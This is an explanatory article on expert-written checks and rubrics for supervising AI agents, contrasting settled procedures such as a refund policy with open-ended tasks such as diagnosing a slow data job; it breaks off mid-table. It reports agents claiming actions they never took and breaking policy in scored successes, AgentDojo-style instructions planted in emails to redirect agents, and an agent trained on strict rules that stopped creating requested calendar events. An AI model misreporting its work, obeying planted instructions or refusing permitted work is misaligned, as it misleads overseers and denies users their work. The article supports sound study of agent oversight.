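# Expert-written checks for supervising AI agents on tasks with no established workflow

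## What an expert-written check is and how it supervises an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads the task, calls a tool such as a shell, a file editor or a database, reads the result, and chooses the next call, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Companies use agents to write code, analyse data and answer customers, and a single attempt can take more steps than a person would want to read. Expert-written checks are one way to supervise agents. An expert in the field writes down a condition that the work must meet, and a program or a second language model then checks each attempt against it, so a condition written once can be applied thousands of times.

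### Runs, trajectories and end states

In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop to refund a $60 kettle. The shop's written policy is to confirm the customer's identity, find the order, check that the kettle arrived within the last 30 days, get a supervisor's approval for refunds over $100, refund the original card, and send a confirmation. An agent with access to the order database and the payment system handles the request.

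A run is one attempt by the agent at this task. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and tool results in that run. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) distinguish four kinds of information in each step: the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action it takes, and what the environment returns. They say trajectories often exceed 40 steps when agents fix reported software faults. The end state is what exists when the run is over. In this task, it consists of a refund record, a resolved ticket and a confirmation in the outbox.

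It is easy to confuse the trajectory with the end state, because an agent usually closes with a message about what it has done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company's engineers, separates them with a flight-booking agent. The sentence "Your flight has been booked" belongs to the trajectory; the end state is whether the database holds a reservation. (The guide has its own words for run, trajectory and end state: trial, transcript and outcome. The field has not settled on one vocabulary.)

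A check is a stated condition on the trajectory, the end state or both. With $t$ for the trajectory and $e$ for the end state, it is a function

$$c(t, e) \in \{\text{pass}, \text{fail}, \text{cannot tell}\}.$$

"The refund equals the price paid" is a condition on $e$, and "the agent confirmed the customer's identity before it opened the order" is a condition on $t$. "The closing message agrees with the refund record" is a condition on both.

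The third value matters when evidence is missing. If the log lost the identity service's reply, for example, a forced yes or no would either count a logging fault against the agent or credit it with a step that nobody can confirm. When a language model applies the check (a judge model), Anthropic recommends allowing it to answer "Unknown", because otherwise it may make up a verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a proposal for building checks into agents, points out that such a check decides whether one execution meets a condition and proves nothing about all possible executions, so an agent that passes on one run may fail on the next.

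A rubric is the list of checks for one task, often with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the word to educational measurement and say an evaluator should be able to verify each item independently of the others. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write 1,559 checks for 75 prompts, with between 10 and 40 for each. Longer rubrics make perfect scores less common. An agent that satisfies each of twenty independent checks 95% of the time satisfies all twenty in about 36% of runs. On the June 2026 leaderboard for those 75 prompts, the best model had a pass rate of 40.4%, where a pass meant meeting every check.

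### Results and actions

A result check depends only on the end state, so it returns the same verdict on any two runs that end in the same state, whatever happened along the way.

Checking the result leaves the agent free to choose its route. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final database with a prepared correct one, so an agent may look things up in any order, recover from a failed call or ask the customer an extra question. Result checks also catch unfinished work that would look complete to someone reading the agent's files. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.5-Plus produced a good briefing on a company's competitors but wrote the calendar entries and notes to loose files, although the task required them to be in the calendar and notes applications.

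The drawback is that an agent that skips the identity check, but happens to be dealing with the real customer, leaves the same refund record as a careful one. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to find out how common this is. They searched runs scored as successes on tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, for violations such as actions against policy, false statements about the policy, claims of actions the agent never took, and invented prices or dates. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation.

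That range is only a rough indication, because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents under study. The researchers also found faults in the benchmark when they analysed 131 cases by hand, including tasks that leave out legitimate things an agent might do. Some violations also matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) covers runs with a perfect score on tau-bench's successor. In 449 of the 723 recorded violations, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which seems minor. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic in prose when it should have called the calculator, which will eventually produce a wrong bill.

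An action check depends on the trajectory, so it catches the missing identity check. It also catches an agent that reaches the right result by luck. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that require an agent to fetch data, stage it, read it back, allocate and write, in that order. When an update changes the agent's behaviour, these tests flag the change even if the final numbers are still right. But an agent can pass an action check by following every step of the refund policy and still refund $600 for a $60 kettle. The trajectory also records only what the tools reported, so if the payment system returns "accepted" and later drops the transaction, the log shows no error even though the customer never received the money.

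The distinction between outcome and process supervision comes from work on models that reason in text. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each sound step towards that answer. According to *GroundEval* (2026), *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) showed that supervising outcomes alone can reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. An agent's actions can be inspected as well as its reasoning. *GroundEval* scores only observable events such as tool use, on the grounds that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

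### Reward, filter, gate

People use checks at three stages of an agent's development and use. During training, a check can serve as a reward. The model makes many runs, the verdicts on each run are combined into a number (often a weighted average), and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Mehta and colleagues used expert-written rubrics to train a small model (4 billion parameters) this way, and the share of checks it met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and so has a financial interest in the finding, though the effect is large.

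Checks can be used to decide which finished runs to keep. In *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary desktop software, a run becomes a training demonstration only if it passes checks on the complete task. For one office task, these checks cover the PDF the agent made, an update to an earlier record, and whether the source material is still intact. Checks can also be used to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues had models attempt each of a set of real software repairs 16 times and used a rubric to choose among the attempts. With the better of two models, the chosen attempt solved 54.2% of the tasks, and the method beat every other way of choosing by at least 3.5 points. A language model wrote those rubrics after exploring the code, so the result supports filtering by rubric but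 is not evidence about expert authorship.

The remaining use of a check is during the run, either as a gate, which blocks the agent until it complies, or as a warning, which it may ignore. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests both, with reminders that appear after the agent edits a file and gates that reopen the work when the agent tries to finish. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Althoubi places the check earlier, before a shell command takes effect. His verifier caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones.

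In the middle of a run, the function can use only the trajectory so far and a state that is still changing. Most result checks can then only return "cannot tell", but many action checks can already give a verdict. Early verdicts are critical for checks that ban an action, because a gate that forbids deleting source data prevents the deletion, while a filter with the same condition only discards the run after the data are gone.

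The harm a bad check does also depends on how it is used. Checks can fail a good run (a false rejection) or pass a bad one (a false acceptance). A false rejection wastes one run in a filter and halts sound work at a gate. It is probably most harmful in training, because the model learns to avoid a good method.

### A settled procedure and an unsettled one

An established workflow is a sequence of steps that competent practitioners agree on and can write down before the task begins. The kettle refund has one because the policy gives the steps and, where it matters, their order. For example, the identity check comes before the order page because that page shows a home address. A clerk who pays first and confirms identity afterwards has broken the policy. The expert can therefore take action checks straight from the document, and Anthropic's guide does roughly that in an invented refund example.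 Its checks require tool calls that verify identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. Separate checks require the end state to include a resolved ticket and a processed refund.

In a second invented task, a retailer runs a nightly job that reads the day's sales and rebuilds the tables behind the morning reports. The job used to take 40 minutes but now takes five hours, so the reports are late. An agent has to find the cause and repair it without changing what the tables contain.

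An experienced data engineer may well advise starting with a profiler, a tool that records which parts of a program use up the processor's time. This is reasonable advice, and it easily becomes the check "The agent ran a profiler before it changed any code." This is a route check, meaning one that requires a particular action or order of actions.

Other methods would work just as well. The agent could get the query plan, the database's outline of how it will carry out a query, and notice that the database reads the entire sales table instead of using an index to go straight to one day's rows. It could compare this week's timing logs with last month's and find the one stage that grew from five minutes to four hours. Or it could search past versions of the code with Git, the program many software teams use to store them. According to Git's manual, the user marks an old version as good and a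 recent one as bad, then repeatedly tests the version Git picks between them, so that 675 remaining versions need only about ten more tests. The suggested labels for a slowdown are "fast" and "slow". All of these methods could lead to the same cause, such as an edit three weeks ago that rewrote a date condition so that the database could no longer use its index.

With that cause, running the profiler is the weakest way to start. The job spends the night waiting for the database, and a profile of processor time shows very little about a program that is waiting. (The performance engineer Brendan Gregg lists the study of waiting time as a separate method in *Performance Analysis Methodology*.) So this one line of the rubric falsely rejects an agent that read the query plan and fixed the job in ten minutes, and falsely accepts an agent that ran the profiler, ignored the output and rewrote the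 wrong function.

Replacing the profiler with another method would not help. Searching past versions finds nothing if the code never changed and the sales table grew. Timing logs are useful only if somebody wrote them, and a query plan does not show a failing network drive. Gregg documents more than twenty methods and recommends trying several on a given problem, naming six as examples. Nobody can write this workflow down in advance because the right method depends on the cause, which the agent has been sent to find.

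### The expert's knowledge and the expert's route

The engineer knows that people who guess at the cause of a slowdown tend to change the wrong thing, and Gregg lists changing things at random until the problem goes away among his "anti-methods". But she has expressed that knowledge as her own habit, so a check that follows her wording literally enforces the habit. The more general condition is that the agent found out where the time was going before it changed the code, and the profiler, the query plan, the logs and the version search can all satisfy it. A check for this condition is an evidence requirement, which means it checks that the agent had established a given fact, by any sound means, before acting on it.

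*DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing methods because they compare trajectories with a single reference path, which penalises legitimate exploration. Anthropic reports from its own practice that checking for an exact sequence of tool calls is too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better. That advice is useful for the slow job but incomplete, because an agent could copy customer records to an outside service while repairing the job, and the finished tables would look the same.

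Grading the result doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone has to decide in advance which results count. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic thinks the customer got a better solution, but the airline might consider it a failure.

A check that asks for evidence instead of a particular route can still reject valid work. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents must establish several facts before they act. When its developers replayed runs that reached those facts by unusual means, the evaluator rejected four valid ones. Two had retrieved the information by another path, one had obtained the same fact from a different tool, and one had combined several observations. The developers corrected the evaluator's date handling and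 repeated the whole audit before the final evaluation. All 656 reference solutions pass, but they are a poor test for this kind of error because each follows the route its author had in mind.

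## Deriving checks from an established procedure

When a company has already written down how to do a job, the expert mostly translates the written steps into checks. For example, the six steps of the refund policy for the $60 kettle become nine checks.

| Kind | Check | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Required lookup | The identity service returned a match for this customer | Trajectory |
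| Required lookup | The agent read the order record, and its delivery date falls within the last 30 days | Trajectory |
| Authorisation | If refunds on the order total more than $100, a supervisor approved that amount before the refund | Trajectory |
| Order of steps | The identity match came before the agent opened the order page | Trajectory |
| Order of steps | The agent read the delivery date before it issued the refund | Trajectory |
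| Forbidden change | No money went to any card except the original one | End state |
| Forbidden change | No other order, address or account changed | End state, compared with the start |
| Final record | The order has exactly one refund, equal to the price paid | End state |
| Final record | The ticket is resolved, and the outbox holds a confirmation with the right amount | End state |

Even here the translation takes some judgement. The delivery date has to come from the order record, because a customer who wants a refund may misremember when the kettle arrived. The approval check passes automatically for a $60 refund. An agent could refund a $150 order in two payments of $75, though, and the policy does not settle whether that needs approval. The expert can ask whoever owns the policy and write the answer into the check. (In the table, the owner has decided that the limit applies to the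 total.)

The check on other orders and addresses doesn't come from any line in the policy. Procedures for people mostly list what to do, and their writers don't think to forbid a clerk from editing another customer's address. An agent's mistakes are less predictable, so the expert compares the database before and after the run and allows only the changes the task requires.

For a refund over $100, the steps have to satisfy

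$$\text{identity} \prec \text{order page} \prec \{\text{delivery date}, \text{approval}\} \prec \text{refund} \prec \text{confirmation},$$

where $a \prec b$ means that $a$ comes before $b$. Six steps have 720 possible orders, and two of them satisfy this condition, since it makes no difference whether the agent checks the delivery date before or after it asks for approval. A check that demanded the exact sequence in the policy would accept only one of the two.

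### How much the order matters

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) breaks the airline, retail and telecom policies in the successor to tau-bench into individual requirements. The retail policy contains 28, and its rules on returns resemble the kettle policy. The order must have the status "delivered", the customer must confirm which items are going back, and the refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent must also look the customer up by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer supplies a user ID. It must get an explicit yes before it changes the database.

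Only one of the 28 requirements depends on order in the researchers' sense, meaning that one required action must follow the outcome of another. Most of the others are facts or agreements that the agent needs before it acts but can gather in any order. A program that checks only the refund call's arguments can't verify any of the 28, because the customer's yes and the order's status appear elsewhere in the trajectory.

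In telecom, 27 of the 50 requirements depend on order, and 20 of those come from a troubleshooting manual for mobile phones. If a customer has no signal, the agent has them look at the status bar, turn off airplane mode if it is on, check the SIM card, and reset the network settings if they are wrong. After the reset, the customer has to restart the phone. This is diagnosis, like the search for the cause of the slow nightly job, but the likely faults were known in advance, so the manual lists the tests in a sensible order.

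PolicyGuide applies such requirements while the agent is working. A language model converts the policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for counting it as done. The researchers compared each graph with its policy by hand. Whenever the customer writes, a second model traces the agent's progress through the graph to the first unfinished step and reminds the agent to complete it. A fact such as the delivery status counts only if a tool returned it.

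Kang and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completes in all four attempts. With GPT-5.4, the average over the three policies rose from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, which rose from 0.19 to 0.61, while the small gain in retail (0.60 to 0.61) was not statistically significant. The researchers also examined the order of events in 160 telecom runs per system. The agent solved the task and followed the procedure throughout in 56.2% of the guided runs, compared with 17.5% of the unguided ones.

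These results fit the researchers' explanation that a workflow graph helps most where order matters most, although three policies are too few to establish a pattern. The graph also helped only when a second model enforced it from outside the agent. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the full system scored 0.73 and an agent with no graph scored 0.58. When the researchers removed the second model and put the graph in the agent's own instructions, the score was 0.35. However, conversations took more than five times as long with the full system.

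### Procedures that leave room for judgement

Clinical guidelines state which findings support a diagnosis, but someone still has to judge whether a particular patient's findings fit. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) use graded scores for this judgment in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*. Their system, GLEAN, evaluates agents that review hospital records, request examinations and then make a diagnosis. The patients had one of three abdominal diseases: diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis.

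GLEAN retrieves guidelines for the diagnosis that the agent chose. At each step $i$, a judge model considers whether the step agrees with the guideline, and GLEAN records the probability $s_i$ that the model gives to "yes". For a run of $T$ steps with one guideline, the total is

$$S_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \beta^{\,T-i} \log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}.$$

A step raises the total if $s_i$ is above one half and lowers it if $s_i$ is below. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the next, because early steps are based on little information. A statistical model fitted to 100 runs with known outcomes then converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. If that probability is too uncertain, GLEAN also scores the run against guidelines for two competing diagnoses, since steps that fit a competing diagnosis equally well are weak evidence.

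The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct run scores higher than a randomly picked incorrect one (guessing gives 0.5). With the larger of two models, GLEAN reached 0.99 for diverticulitis (compared with 0.91 for the best competing method for that disease), 0.96 for cholecystitis (compared with 0.85) and 0.91 for pancreatitis (compared with 0.86). When an agent made 16 attempts at each case and GLEAN picked one, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%.

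The guidelines seem to account for much of this. In a test with the smaller model, the AUROC was 0.63 with an empty placeholder, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text. But a single probability doesn't show which requirement the agent broke, so it is more useful for choosing among runs, or deciding which ones a doctor should read, than for correcting an agent. Three clinicians who reviewed 50 runs used it roughly this way, and one comment was that the scores helped them know where to look. Zhang and colleagues also warn that guidelines can be flawed or out of date.

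### Checking the commands as well as the data

Data engineering can have an established workflow if a platform imposes one. Bauplan's data platform lets users branch and merge tables, much as Git does with code. The company's standard practice is to write new data to a separate branch, validate it there, and merge it only if it is sound. In *Skill Issues*, Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues (2026) built 780 tasks on the platform, with checks on the commands an agent uses, the actions it must avoid, the resulting data and the final reply.

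In one task, the agent must total subway trips for every pair of stations. The checks look for the commands that create a branch, run the job and merge the result, and they require the shared main branch to stay unchanged. A script then recalculates the totals from the source data and compares them with the agent's table. Checking for the commands is fair because the user's request specifies the branch workflow. In most tasks, the agent can issue them from the command line or from a Python script without penalty.

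Such a list can also be too strict. In another task, a user wants to understand how support tickets divide into categories. One check requires the reply to contain the exact words "distribution of ticket categories", so a good answer headed "Tickets by category" would fail.

The researchers used the fraction of checks passed to improve the platform's skills, which are instruction files that the agent can open. An automatic optimiser rewrote each file, ran the agent again and kept the versions that scored higher. Scores on unseen tasks rose by 12.0% on average and by up to 28.6%. Some of that gain may come from better compliance with the checks rather than better data work, because the optimiser reworded a file's description when the agent had failed to open a file that a check required. A language model wrote the checks, and domain experts reviewed only a sample of them.

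### Written rules that reject good work

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) counts how often rules from a written policy misfire. The study uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and other text that an agent reads. AgentDojo has no policy of its own, so Yu wrote a one-page security policy each for banking, travel and office work. Software compiled these policies into rules that a program applies to every tool call. One rule blocks payments to anyone who is neither named by the user nor found in the account's history.

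The rules marked 71 of 570 successful training runs as violations. In 26 of the 71, the supposed violation was the change the user had requested.

Yu found these cases by replaying runs that the model had produced before any training and looking for successful ones in which the rules refused a change to the data. The rules are a fixed program, so they give the same verdicts on a recorded run as on a live one. Each refusal includes the name of the rule that caused it, which makes it easy to trace. Measuring false rejections this way requires separate evidence that a run was good, which AgentDojo provides with its own test of success.

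In one of the training tasks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number was in the bill and not in the request. In others, the user wanted calendar events or a shared file but had not spelled out the title, the participants or the file's identifier. The replay also exposed a fault in a task set aside for testing. To decide whether the user had requested a change, one rule searched for twelve words and phrases such as "schedule", "update" and "move". The user had written "add an event", which contains none of them. With the rules switched on as a gate, the untrained agent's success on travel tasks that require a change fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. (The sample is small: two tasks under seven attacks each, so nine successes became three.)

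The same rule was also too lenient. It checks only that the user requested some change, so an attacker's calendar event can pass if the user has asked for a different change. One attack succeeded this way. A longer list of words would fix the first problem but not this one.

The bill is harder to deal with because, if the rule trusted account numbers in files, an attacker could plant a false bill and redirect the payment, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. Somebody responsible for the policy has to decide which error is worse.

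The rules were still useful. When Yu trained the agent to avoid the calls the rules blocked, the attack success rate on unseen tasks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. But the agent also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success rate on travel tasks that required one fell to zero.

### Checks that agree with a mistaken specification

Some of Yu's faults arose when the policy was turned into rules. One remedy is to generate the task and its checks from a single source, as Rana and Ivanov (2026) do for purchasing and manufacturing in *Anchor*. A domain expert and an engineer describe a business process in terms of decisions, rules and an objective, such as the lowest cost. Software turns this specification into the agent's instructions, the starting database, a reference solution and the checks. Ten practitioners spent about 40 hours in total on the project, which produced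 300 tasks.

The checks cover only the final database, not the sequence of actions, so any plan that obeys the rules and reaches the best possible value gets full marks. Two tests confirm that the parts are consistent with each other. On all 300 tasks, an agent that does nothing scores zero and the reference solution gets full marks. Rana and Ivanov contrast this with tau-bench, citing earlier work in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

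These tests compare the specification with things generated from it, so they cannot reveal that the specification is wrong. Suppose the kettle shop also refuses refunds on earphones once the packet has been opened, and the expert forgets to mention it. The instructions would omit the rule, the reference solution would refund the earphones and the checks would approve the refund, so both tests would succeed. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge the problem. The practitioners spent half of their 40 hours reviewing generated tasks, which is a better safeguard because they know the business independently of the specification.

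Written procedures often have gaps because the people who use them can fill the gaps themselves. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic's procedure for registering patients in which two steps require staff to verify their insurance. Neither step explains how, and it is unclear why the procedure needs both. The clinic's staff probably know, but an expert who turned the document into checks without asking them would have to guess. In the benchmark's first version, a language model drafted the procedures and people corrected them. For the current version, *SOP Bench*, human experts wrote the procedures, which cover 12 business domains and more than 2,000 tasks.

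### What the procedure provides for free

The expert who wrote the refund checks could take the steps from the policy the shop had already agreed on. The policy also included the order of the steps and the reason for putting the identity check first.

The shop also has the authority to settle disputes. If two experts disagree about whether a split refund needs approval, the policy's owner can decide, and whatever the owner decides is correct. The 30-day limit is likewise correct because the shop set it. Medical guidelines have less of this authority, since a committee can agree on a criterion and still be wrong about patients.

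The engineer who writes checks for the slow nightly job has none of these advantages. Her employer could make the profiler compulsory, but that would not change how well either the profiler or a colleague's query plan reveals a missing index.

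## Finding out what experts require when no procedure exists

The engineer with the slow nightly job has no policy to translate, so somebody has to find out what she and her colleagues require of a good repair. That takes far longer than translating a policy. It is worth first checking whether the experts share an unwritten workflow.

### Testing for an established workflow

The test is to have several experts independently write down the steps they would take on the same task. Suppose four data engineers do this for the nightly job. One would find the cause with a profiler, another with the query plan, another with the timing logs, and the last by searching past versions. But all four would work on a copy of the database and finish by comparing the new tables with the old ones.

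Any two of these lists contain four distinct steps between them and share two, an overlap of one half. The engineers all agree on the copy and the comparison, but no two agree on how to find the cause. The job therefore has an established workflow at the start and end but none in the middle. The engineers can write action checks for the start and end much as the shop did for refunds.

High overlap between the experts' answers can be misleading too. If all four had taken the same training course, they might all have written "profiler", even though someone who has read the query plan can skip it without harm. The experts should therefore come from different teams or employers, and someone should check what would go wrong if a colleague skipped each shared step. Skipping the copy, for example, could damage tables that people are using.

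Low overlap is harder to interpret, because experts may do the same things and forget to mention them.

### What experts leave out

Researchers in surgical education have measured how much experts forget to mention. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study in which three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a reference list they had built with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions.

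With omissions on that scale, two surgeons who operate identically would give accounts that look quite different. If each mentions a share $p = 0.49$ of the actions, independently of the other, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.74} \approx 0.32.$$

So an overlap of a third does not show that a task lacks a workflow. The test needs a second round, in which each expert sees the merged list and says which of the others' steps they would also take. If the lists converge, the task already had a workflow, but if the engineers still prefer their own ways of finding the cause, it probably doesn't have one.

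The usual explanation for the omissions is that years of practice make knowledge automatic and so hard to put into words. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering that knowledge. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several, including watching people work, having them think aloud, prompting their memory with questions, and going back over critical incidents. Even with prompting, surgeons in the cricothyrotomy study described only 66% of the steps, up from 44% without it.

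Interviewing more people helps. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same operation. They asked about its goal, when to perform it and when not to, the actions and decisions, and the standard for doing it well. Each surgeon corrected their own account, and the researchers then merged the six and sent the result back to all of them. Trainees who learned from the merged version scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, compared with 15.14 for trainees who had the usual course. (The test used a checklist from the same interviews, and the instructor was one of the six surgeons, so the comparison favours the new course.)

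For a task like the nightly job, though, even a complete description of the engineer's approach wouldn't show which parts of it a good repair needs. With enough prompting, she would remember which profiler settings she uses and how long she lets the profiler run, but this would only add detail about how she works.

### Having experts judge attempts

A better way to find that out is to show her other people's work and ask whether she would accept it.

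It helps to start by restating what the task is for. The agent was told to "make the nightly job faster" because store managers need correct figures by seven in the morning. Finishing the managers' tables first and leaving an archive table until noon might satisfy the managers without making the job any faster.

The next step is to collect attempts that differ in both method and quality. They can come from agents, from colleagues' past repairs, or from someone who makes mistakes on purpose. For *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law by Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), experts could run several leading models on a draft task and revise the task based on the results. The collection should include good work done by an unusual method and bad work done by the usual one. Otherwise method and quality will be correlated, and nobody can tell which one the expert is responding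 to.

Each expert then judges the attempts alone and says what decided each verdict. For the nightly job, the notes might look like this.

| Attempt | Verdict | What decided it | Candidate requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the profiler, ignored the output, rewrote the wrong function | Fail | "It was guessing" | The agent knew where the time was going before it changed the code |
| Read the query plan, repaired the date condition | Pass | It found the cause, and the tables match | The same requirement, met another way |
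| Found the faulty edit and undid all of it, including a correction to sales tax | Fail | The reports now show the wrong tax | The tables contain what they did before |
| Stopped building a table that took an hour | Fail | "Somebody will look for that on Monday" | Every table still exists |

Experts seldom give their reasons in this form. The engineer's first comment on the failed profiler run might be "It didn't use the profiler properly." To find out what she means, the interviewer changes one detail and asks whether her verdict would change. If the agent had ignored the profiler and read the query plan, she would have passed it, so using the profiler isn't a requirement. If it had rewritten the right function by luck, she might say that she would accept the repair but wouldn't trust the agent with the next one. That answer shows that she cares about the diagnosis as well as the result.

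*OpenRubrics* (2025) automates part of finding out what experts require. A model compares a preferred response with a rejected one and drafts criteria from the differences, and the researchers keep the criteria that reproduce the preference. But two responses differ in many ways, and a model given only the preference has to guess which difference mattered, whereas an expert can say which one did.

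Surgeons also use examples of good and bad work when they design assessments. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has interviewers ask experts for examples of effective and ineffective performance, errors they have made or seen, and the most critical step. It suggests that interviewing can stop when new interviews add nothing, typically after more than 15 experts. The same stopping rule works for attempts, since more are unlikely to help once several in a row have produced no new reasons.

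The evidence for having experts judge attempts is indirect, because the surgical studies compare prompted accounts with unprompted ones, and nobody in them judges a stranger's work. A bad attempt probably works well as a prompt, since it is easier to notice that a table is missing than to think in advance of forbidding its removal.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts who judge attempts one after another tend to change their standards as they go. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and described how people need criteria to grade but learn from grading what their criteria should be.

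Suppose the engineer has accepted two repairs that added an index to the sales table. While reviewing a third that does the same, she notices that the index slows down every sale at the tills because the database has to update it each time. She now has a new requirement, and she may have been wrong to accept the earlier two. She can correct this by keeping all the attempts and reviewing them again against her final list of requirements.

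Reviewing attempts can change an expert's standards for the worse. An expert who has just seen three terrible attempts may accept a mediocre one. The interviewer can ask what harm a new standard prevents and drop the standard if the expert can't name any. Showing each expert the attempts in a different order also helps, because standards that depend on the order will show up as disagreements between experts.

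Some researchers avoid the problem by not showing annotators any attempts. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote criteria from the user's request alone so that nobody could tailor a criterion to a particular response. This can work when a careful reader can infer what the request implies, as in one of the paper's examples, where a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. It is less suitable for the nightly job, where a reader can't tell from the request that an index could slow down the tills.

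A reasonable compromise is to show the experts one set of attempts while they build the list and hold back another set to test it on. Drift will probably continue after that, and some developers revise their rubrics again during training.

### When experts disagree

When several experts judge the same attempts, some of their verdicts will conflict. The right response to a conflict depends on its cause, and the quickest way to find the cause is to tell each expert the other's reason for their verdict.

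When experts disagree about an agent's work, often some of them have missed something. For example, one engineer might fail a repair because the agent left a copy of the customer table in a shared folder, while three others pass it because they didn't look there. When they hear the reason, they change their verdicts, and the requirement to leave no such copies can become a check.

Sometimes the conflict is a matter of taste. One engineer marks down a repair because it uses a single long query where she would have written three short ones. When asked whether she would send it back, she says no. Her preference should not become a check, because that check would fail work she accepts.

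In a real dispute, experts still disagree after explaining their reasons. Suppose a repaired job adds up sales in a different order, so that rounding changes a few totals in the last decimal place. One engineer insists that the tables must be identical, while another considers the difference harmless, even though both know all the facts. Unlike the kettle shop, the engineers have no policy to consult, but they can ask the finance team, which uses the reports, whether a difference that small would cause problems in its accounts. If the team decides, its answer can become a check. If nobody has the authority or the evidence to decide, the requirement should stay out of the rubric, and a person should review the runs it affects.

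Voting is a poor substitute for this conversation. The copied customer table, for example, would lose by three votes to one. The surgical figures suggest that such cases are common. If each expert independently mentions 27% of the decisions that matter, two experts will both mention a given decision only 7% of the time, while at least one of six will mention it 85% of the time. The 85% is probably lower in practice, because experts may find the same things hard to articulate. So it makes sense to collect everything that any expert mentions and then discuss it.

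*RubricBench* is stricter. Two annotators list criteria independently, and a senior reviewer merges the lists, keeping only agreed criteria. This removes matters of taste, but it could also remove a requirement that only one annotator noticed, unless the reviewer asks the other annotator about it.

*APEX-Agents* gives a rough idea of how far experts agree with each other's requirements. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of the 480 from scratch, partly to check whether the rubrics were fair. They found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of these 96 tasks. The rubrics have about four criteria per task and include only essential requirements, which probably leaves experts less to disagree about.

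Reviewers were much less satisfied with SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The two figures are not directly comparable. But SWE-bench took its tests from programmers' existing repairs, and a test written alongside one repair can easily require details that another good repair lacks.

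### Rubrics by the people who did the work

The most thorough example of experts drafting checks is *PaperBench*, in which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They wrote the rubric for each paper with one of its original authors.

Each rubric in *PaperBench* is a tree. The top node is a statement such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The levels below it cover the individual contributions, then the experiments behind each one, and so on down to requirements that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. Each requirement at the bottom passes or fails, and each node above is scored as the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. The 20 trees contain 8,316 bottom requirements, or about 416 per paper.

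Each task also comes with an addendum in which the authors clarify unclear passages in their paper and say which parts an agent can ignore. The papers don't include this information, so an outside expert could only have guessed at it.

The rubrics are based on each paper rather than its authors' code. Starace and colleagues do not expect that code to get full marks, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs. Agents are not allowed to look at it, so they have to work out for themselves how to reproduce the results. The best agent scored 21.0% when the benchmark appeared in April 2025. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, so a low score partly reflects how demanding the rubrics are.

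Each rubric took an expert several full days of work, spread over weeks of drafting, review and revision. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality.

### Rubrics by language models

A model can draft a rubric in minutes, and *RubricBench* measures how much worse that rubric is than one written by a human. A judge model sees a request and two responses and has to pick the one that people preferred. It does this with no rubric, with a model-written rubric, and with the human-written one. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct picks for three of the seven judges.

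| Judge model | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
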